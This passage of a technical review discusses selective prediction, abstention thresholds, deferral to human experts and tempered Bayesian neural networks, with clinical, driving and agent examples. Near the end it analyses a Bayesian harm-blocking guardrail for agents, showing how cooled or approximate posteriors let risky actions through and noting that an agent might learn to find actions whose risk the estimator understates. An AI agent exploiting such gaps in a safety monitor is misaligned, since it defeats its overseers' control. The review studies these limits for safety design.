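| Rule for answering | Answered, small model | Limits broken | Answered, larger model | Limits broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, certified threshold | 43% | 15 | 56% | 5 |
| Learned score, certified threshold | 38% | 5 | 56% | 3 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV method | 33% | 4 | 60% | 6 |
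| Conformal sets, answer if only one option remains | 54% | 14 | 74% | 9 |

Without any shift, a 90% certificate would allow about 3 failures in 27 tests on average. The learned score came close to that, while the top probability on the small model failed much more often. The conformal sets do not guarantee a limit on errors among answered cases. The tests share questions across the three training runs, so the 27 results are not independent and the counts are only descriptive.

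The top probability and the learned score ranked errors almost equally well in the shifted environments, and the certification procedure was the same, so the scores probably differ in how well their thresholds transfer. A top probability of 0.8 may mean something different with 4 options than with 77, while the learned score also depends on the number of options and the gap between the best two. Under a shift, the choice of score can therefore affect whether the limit holds, as well as how many cases the system answers. Tempering a BNN could have a similar effect, since it changes how confidence on familiar inputs compares with confidence on unfamiliar ones. Saeed and colleagues tested no BNNs, so this is a conjecture.

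With a 5% error target, the full method never exceeded the limit with either model, but only because it answered so few of the shifted cases (none with the small model and 1.4% with the larger one). There were too few calibration cases to certify an error rate that low unless the answers were almost all correct. In some environments, no threshold would have helped. On two tasks with many options, even the small model's most confident 5% of answers were wrong 30–60% of the time.

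One of their monitors, a running total of how unusual the inputs looked, detected new subject areas in 97–98% of simulated streams, within about 12 cases. It almost never detected a change in how common each answer was, because each input still looked familiar. Another monitor, which tested the proportions of predicted answers, detected that change in 95–99% of streams after about 36 cases, with false alarms in 6–10% of streams that had not changed.

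Switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm helped in most environments, but often not enough to keep errors within the limit. On exam questions, the share of streams that exceeded the limit fell from 98% to 44% for the small model and from 100% to 84% for the larger one. Recalibrating on 160 new labelled cases worked well for one task, where the small model answered 45% of cases with 4.5% errors. On another task, the small model answered only 1.2% of cases and got 40% of those wrong.

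### A score built to separate right from wrong answers

The 2025 likelihood-ratio selectors try to improve the score itself. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, treat each answer as a choice between two hypotheses, that the classifier is right or that it is wrong. A classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, says that the best score for this choice is the ratio of how common the input is among correctly classified cases to how common it is among misclassified ones. By Bayes' rule,

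$$\frac{p(x\mid \text{right})}{p(x\mid \text{wrong})} = \frac{P(\text{right}\mid x)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid x)} \times \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}$$

The last factor is the same for every input, so the ratio ranks cases exactly as Chow's rule does. The network's top probability also gives this ranking if it equals the true chance that the prediction is correct for each input.

Heng and Soh avoid relying on that condition by estimating the ratio from distances. They sort the training examples into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong, then measure how far a new input's internal features are from each group. They report that their selectors consistently outperformed existing scores across vision and language tasks with covariate shift.

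These selectors improve the ranking, but they don't certify a threshold. The estimate also depends on training examples that the classifier got wrong, and a large network may get very few wrong. A clinic could combine such a score with a BNN's uncertainty and then certify a threshold for the combined score, as it would for any other score.

### What a limit on average errors says about one patient

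A Bayesian can object that none of these guarantees applies to an individual patient, whereas the posterior gives a probability for each scan. A 1% limit covers all the answered cases together. If 4% of them contain a rare kind of lesion and the system gets 20% of those wrong, they add only 0.8 percentage points to the overall error rate, and the limit can still hold.

An error limit also leaves out information that a doctor needs. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, consider a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" will probably be right and count as a success, but knowing about the 30% risk could change the patient's care. Their method trains a separate model to withhold predictions whose stated risk is unreliable, so that among accepted patients with a stated risk of 30%, about 30% develop cancer. This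 is more informative than an error limit, but it is still an average over patients with the same stated risk.

The objection is right about what the limits leave out, but a posterior can supply it only if its assumptions hold for this patient. Lawal and colleagues note that no method can guarantee its coverage at every possible input from a finite sample. The Bayesian probability gets its precision from the prior and the likelihood, which for neural networks are mostly chosen by convention. Tempering weakens the objection further, because people usually choose the temperature by its average score on held-out cases. In the earlier example of the faint lesion, the confidence was 0.86 or 0.93 depending on the temperature, so the number for the single patient also depends on an average, but has no proven limit on errors.

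A clinic can narrow the gap by certifying groups of patients separately. With ten groups, and 95% confidence that all ten limits hold, each group needs 528 error-free answers for a 1% limit, or 5,280 in total. Rare conditions supply too few cases for this. If a hospital sees a certain lesion ten times a year, even the 299 answers needed to certify a single group on its own would take thirty years to collect. Until then, the hospital has only the model's own probability for such a patient. If the hospital can recognise the lesion, it can refer every case, whatever the model's confidence.

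## Handing the case to a human or refusing to act

Premise 5 of the argument for abstention is that whoever or whatever receives the cases the system hands over does better with them than the system would have. If a hospital refers every rare lesion to a specialist, for example, its patients benefit only if the specialist makes fewer mistakes than the model and sees them in time. Temperature affects this premise indirectly, by changing which cases the system hands over and how many.

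### What can follow an abstention

After a system abstains, an expert may decide the case, or a fallback action may keep everyone safe. In some situations neither happens, and doing nothing causes harm.

| After the system abstains | Diagnosis | Driving | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert decides | A specialist reads the scan | A remote operator picks a route around roadworks | The agent asks its user before deleting files |
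| A safe fallback | A nurse takes a sharper photograph | The car parks at the kerb | The agent saves an email as a draft |
| Inaction does harm | A stroke patient waits for treatment | The car stops in front of an ambulance | The agent leaves a hacked server online |

Robotaxis show how a cautious action can go wrong. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a driver who sat behind two stationary Waymo cars at an intersection for 50 minutes and called the police. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency responses, although Waymo's data show that they cause far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Cars can also fail by not stopping, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488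 of its driverless cars after some entered closed freeway lanes or didn't stay stopped for police hand signals. Making the cars stop more readily might prevent some of those failures, but it would block more intersections.

A stationary car is harmless in a parking bay but dangerous on a railway crossing. Chow's rule can account for this difference only if the loss from abstaining depends on the situation, but in practice designers often use a single value. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) stop a language model partway through its reasoning when its estimated chance of success falls below a fixed value for the fallback, which may be a human or a stronger model. On olympiad mathematics problems, a small model that normally solved 16% finished only a tenth of the problems under this rule and got 64% of those right. The other 90% go to the fallback, and the 64%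 doesn't reflect how many of them the fallback solves.

### The joint error of model and human

To judge the whole arrangement, we have to count the errors on both kinds of case:

$$\text{joint error} = \text{coverage}\times\text{selective risk} + (1-\text{coverage})\times\text{human error on deferred cases}$$

Suppose the model answers 70% of scans with a 2% error rate and defers the other 30% to a human, who errs on 15% of them. The joint error is $0.7 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.15 = 5.9\%$. A human who errs on 5% of all scans would do better alone, even though the model's selective risk is only 2%.

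The comparison misleads because the model answers the easy scans. On 1,000 scans, the errors are:

| Who decides | 700 easy scans | 300 deferred scans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Model, then human | 14 | 45 | 59 |

The human alone makes 50 errors, 45 on the deferred scans and 5 on the 700 easy ones. On those easy scans, the human's error rate is 0.7% and the model's is 2%. The human makes the same 45 errors on the deferred scans either way, so the pair makes fewer errors than the human alone only if the model makes fewer than the human on the scans it answers.

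Premise 5 concerns the other 300 scans. If the model would have misread 75 of them, deferral prevents 30 errors and the premise holds, although the human would still do better without the model. If the model would have misread only 40, deferral adds 5 errors. Blurred scans are hard for people too, so a rule that defers scans that are difficult for the model may send the human many that neither can read.

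A clinic may still prefer the pair, accepting nine more errors per thousand scans so that its specialist has 700 fewer to read. But it can't see this trade-off from the selective risk alone.

### Learning to defer

If the aim is a low joint error, the system needs to estimate how often the expert will be right as well as how often it will be right itself. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, build both into the training objective. With $h(x)$ for the model's answer, $m$ for the expert's answer, and $r(x) = 1$ when the system defers, the loss is

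$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0] + \mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\Big]$$

Each indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when its condition is true and 0 otherwise, so this is the joint error again. They prove that the best rule defers when

$$\max_y P(y\mid x) \;\leq\; P(m = y\mid x)$$

that is, when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. Model uncertainty determines only the left side.

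Suppose a specialist has time for only one of two scans. On a blurred scan, the model is right with probability 0.60 and the specialist with probability 0.55. On a sharp scan with a tiny lesion, the probabilities are 0.90 for the model and 0.99 for the specialist. Deferring the blurred scan, where the model is less certain, gives $0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55$ expected errors. Deferring the sharp scan gives $0.40 + 0.01 = 0.41$.

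Unlike a threshold set from labelled cases, this rule depends on the values of a BNN's confidences, not just their order, because it compares each one with a separate estimate for the expert. If cooling raised the confidence on the sharp scan from 0.90 to 0.995, the model would handle that scan instead of passing it to the expert, even if the order of the confidences stayed the same.

To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag add a "defer" output to the network. On every training example, the loss rewards probability on the correct class, and also on "defer" if the expert got that example right. They prove that minimising this loss over all possible functions gives the best rule. The method requires a record of the expert's decisions, which may draw on information the network lacks, such as the patient's history.

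Training the classifier and the deferral rule together matters most when the classifier has limited capacity. In one example, an expert reads a majority group of cases perfectly, but no linear classifier can separate that group's classes. A linear classifier trained to reduce average error on all cases separates the classes poorly in both groups. Joint training can leave the majority group to the expert and fit the classifier to the minority group, where a linear boundary works.

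*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) extends the theory to several experts with different costs. Plain abstention is the special case of one expert with a constant cost. Mao also describes earlier work by Cortes and others, who argued that a confidence threshold is generally not the best rule unless the classifier is the best possible. A two-stage version keeps the classifier fixed and learns only the deferral rule, with proven limits on the extra loss. A clinic could in principle add such a rule to an existing BNN without changing its temperature.

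### What people do with the cases they receive

These methods usually assume that a person makes the same decision on a case whether or not a machine has deferred it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician decided how to treat nine hospital patients with severe breathing problems, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of these.

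The clinicians had no AI help on the first three cases. For the other six, a random half of them saw all the AI's predictions, and the rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions selected for withholding. The researchers used the known diagnoses to select every wrong prediction and a few right ones, so the abstention was much better than any real uncertainty estimate could achieve. The table covers only decisions where the prediction had been selected for withholding.

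| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Unnecessary treatment | Missed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| All predictions, including wrong ones | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the AI had deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed more patients who needed treatment than they did without AI. The drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatment was. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians in the deferral group may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it expressed no opinion.

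Clinicians always saw the no-AI cases first, so practice or fatigue could explain part of the difference from that baseline. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 among those who had, which suggests training might help. However, the experienced group also included more physicians, and the researchers did not design the study to compare subgroups.

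The mix of deferred cases can affect people too. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that deferral rules pass on a disproportionate share of cases from rare classes. On chest X-rays, where 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, three rules deferred about 10% of all images but 38–48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

Then 226 members of the public each classified 150 galaxies as smooth or not smooth, without being told the proportion of each. Participants classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half of the images were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were. They did worst on whichever class was most common, possibly because a long run of identical answers made them doubt themselves and switch. In airport and cancer screening, people tend to miss the rare class instead, so the result may not apply to specialists who know what mix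 to expect.

A clinic could show the specialist the model's uncertain prediction, but the specialist may rely on it too much. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists assessed breast images alongside AI estimates, some of which were wrong. When trainees categorised a case correctly despite a wrong estimate, they changed the patient's management to follow the estimate 19.4% of the time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that such experiments don't show how often this happens in routine practice, and says the evidence of impaired performance is limited.

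Abstention can also change how people treat the answers they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment on personal finance decisions. It compared an AI adviser that always gave advice with one that abstained at random. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice from the abstaining adviser, while people with low confidence in their expertise tended to accept less. The advice was always sound, so people were worse off when they rejected it.

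### Workload against missed disease

Clinics want abstention mainly because specialists are scarce. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, lists two studies in which the AI could dismiss 63% of mammograms by itself and refer the rest. A trial that used AI risk scores to decide how many radiologists should read each scan reduced the number of readings by 44%.

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, measured how such savings might affect disease detection. Using 6,904 retinal photographs that three specialists had each graded, they simulated a workflow in which the software's negative results were final and a specialist read only the positives. For diabetic retinopathy, the specialist would read 7–8% of the images, but the share of diseased images detected fell from 91.7% to 88.4%. Detection of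 blocked retinal veins did not change.

The reported figures imply that the software dismissed 15 of the 417 images (3.6%) in which all three specialists had seen diabetic retinopathy. Its threshold had been set on other data, with a target of missing 1%. Per thousand images, the workflow saves about 920 readings and misses about two more diseased images. Whether that is acceptable depends on how soon the patients with missed disease have another scan.

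The simulation also reuses gradings that the specialists made while reading every image, about 7% of which showed the disease. In the new workflow, more than 70% of the images they read would show it. The studies by Jabbour and Pesenti suggest that people might not grade images the same way in both settings.

Too many referrals can use up the time that abstention was supposed to save. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, a third said the time lost to false alerts of brain bleeding outweighed the tool's benefits. Only 3% trusted the tool when it contradicted their first impression. A warmer posterior usually lowers confidence, so at a fixed threshold it sends more scans for review. If a specialist can read 30 scans a day and a change of temperature raises referrals from 30 to 40 a day, 200 scans will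 be waiting after 20 working days.

Some arrangements call in extra people without using the model's uncertainty. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested one in which a human and an AI both read every mammogram and disagreements go to arbitration. In that 22-reader study, the arrangement's sensitivity and specificity were both no worse than those of two human readers, within a preset margin.

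### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five image and text datasets in which models learn misleading shortcuts. On chest X-rays, for example, a model can learn to recognise the tube used to drain fluid around the lung instead of the fluid itself. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube yet, who may still need a diagnosis.

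Abstaining improved average accuracy on all five datasets, but it helped the worst group least. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, which widened the gap between them from 12 to 20 percentage points. On photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more, because it was most confident about its mistakes there. Results were similar with Monte Carlo dropout, so averaging over an approximate posterior did not solve the problem.

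*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found that clinical models could be overconfident about rare conditions and so fail to abstain where patients most needed a second opinion. Models can also abstain too often. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes systems that are most uncertain about under-represented groups, so members of those groups more often get a decision made without the model's help.

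Cooling the posterior could replace excessive referral of cases from small groups with overconfidence about them. Networks sampled from a posterior often disagree most about groups with few training examples, and cooling removes much of that disagreement without adding any examples. Referral rates would then look more equal across groups, but more of the errors in the small groups would go unreviewed. This is a conjecture, because none of these studies varied the temperature.

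Jones and colleagues had more success changing the model than changing the threshold. When they trained models to be about equally accurate in every group before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy in every group. That training requires group labels, which a clinic may not have.

### Blocking an agent's actions with a bound on harm

An autonomous agent may take thousands of actions with no one available to review them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks an action if any plausible theory of the world implies too high a probability of harm. Averaging over the posterior can obscure that risk when theories that predict little harm hold most of the probability.

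Their main bound works as follows. List the theories from most to least plausible, and keep each one whose posterior probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all those above it. Call the theories kept $\mathcal{I}_\alpha$. If $\tau^*$ is the true theory, $p(\tau^*)$ is its prior probability, and $\alpha < \delta\,p(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at all times and for every action $x$,

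$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau^*) \;\leq\; \max_{\tau\in\mathcal{I}_\alpha} P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau)$$

The proof relies on exact Bayesian updating, under which the posterior probability of the true theory may fall after misleading evidence, but with probability at least $1-\delta$ never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. When this bound holds, the true theory stays in the set, so the most pessimistic theory in the set is at least as pessimistic as the true one.

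The bound depends on strong assumptions: the list of theories is finite or countable, the true theory is on it with a prior above zero, and the posterior is exact. The data need not be independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes next.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on an agent that chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps. Too high a reward caused an explosion that killed the agent. The 1,024 possible reward rules were all equally likely at first. With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, it blocked very few, and the agent often died.

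A limit on the risk of each action can also allow a high risk over many actions. If every action has a 10% chance of killing the agent, the agent has a 93% chance of dying within 25 steps. When the guardrail blocked every action, the episode ended. That was safe in this game, but stopping might not be safe for an agent that runs a power grid.

### What cooling and approximation do to the bound

Bengio and colleagues' proof shows what would go wrong with tempered posteriors, though they don't analyse them. Suppose three theories have equal prior probability and $\delta = 0.1$, so $\alpha$ can be 0.03. After some data, theory C still has a posterior probability of 5%, and under it, a proposed action has a 40% chance of causing harm.

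| | Probability of harm | Posterior, $T=1$ | Posterior, $T=0.5$ | Posterior, $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Theory B | 0.2% | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Theory C | 40% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| Average over the posterior | | 2.1% | 0.3% | 5.7% |
| Cautious bound | | 40% | 0.2% | 40% |

If the limit is 5%, the cautious bound blocks the action at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.5$, theory C falls below the 0.03 cut-off and the guardrail allows the action, even though there is no new evidence that it is safe. The decision changes at about $T = 0.81$.

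The guarantee itself also fails at $T = 0.5$. For example, a coin is fair, but under a rival theory it lands heads 75% of the time. If the two theories start out equally probable and $\delta = 0.1$, the guarantee is that the true theory's posterior probability falls below 0.05 in at most 10% of runs, however long they last. Within 12 tosses, this happens in about 1% of runs at $T = 1$ and in 13% at $T = 0.5$. At $T = 1$, each toss multiplies the odds of the rival theory against the true one by 1.5 for heads or 0.5 for tails, which average 1. At $T = 0.5$, these multipliers are squared to 2.25 and 0.25, which average 1.25, so misleading evidence has too much influence.

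Warming is safer. At $T = 2$ the multipliers average 0.97, and the proof still works if one warms only the likelihood. However, warming keeps more theories in the set, so the guardrail blocks more harmless actions.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent data. After enough observations, the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability assigns harm at least as high a probability as the true theory does. The result still holds under cooling, because cooling never changes which theory is most plausible, and with enough data that is the true one. The result doesn't specify how much data is enough.

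For a BNN, the assumptions are a bigger problem than the temperature. Its weights vary continuously, so no single setting has a prior probability above zero. Replacing them with a list of a million equally likely networks would require $\alpha$ below $5\times10^{-8}$ for $\delta = 0.05$, and the set might include a network that rates nearly any action as unsafe. The list may also omit the true theory.

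Approximation causes a different kind of failure. With a deep ensemble of ten networks, the guardrail can take the maximum over only those ten, so it misses any harm that none of them predicts. MFVI usually covers one peak of the posterior and misses plausible theories at the others. Bengio and colleagues list approximation error as an open problem and warn that an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the estimator understates. They suggest using low-temperature sampling to search for a cautious theory, but this search need not change the posterior that defines the bound.

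### Systems in use and what regulators expect

It is unclear whether any deployed medical, driving or agent system relies on a BNN's uncertainty to decide when to abstain, but abstention itself is already in clinical use. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the AI tagged some examinations as normal and made no confident prediction on others. Radiologists spent less time on the examinations tagged normal, which left more time for the rest.

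Simpler confidence scores are common. The retinal software that Park and colleagues tested is approved by South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety and applies a fixed threshold for each disease. For software agents, *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) presents models that choose tools and route requests, and takes confidence from the output probabilities of a single network. The most fully tested version has an ECE of 2.0% and answers in about 93 milliseconds. A BNN that averaged ten such networks would need about ten times the computation for each decision, and would have to abstain noticeably better to justify the extra computation.

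Regulators seem more interested in how a system behaves than in how it computes its uncertainty. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on medical AI, reports that regulators and professional bodies expect developers to describe calibrated uncertainty and deferral behaviour for each case. It cites European Union legislation and guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, among other sources. It also notes that evaluations of clinical language models rarely report uncertainty.

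For a tempered BNN, such a description would have to include both the temperature and the threshold, because changing either can change which patients see the specialist.
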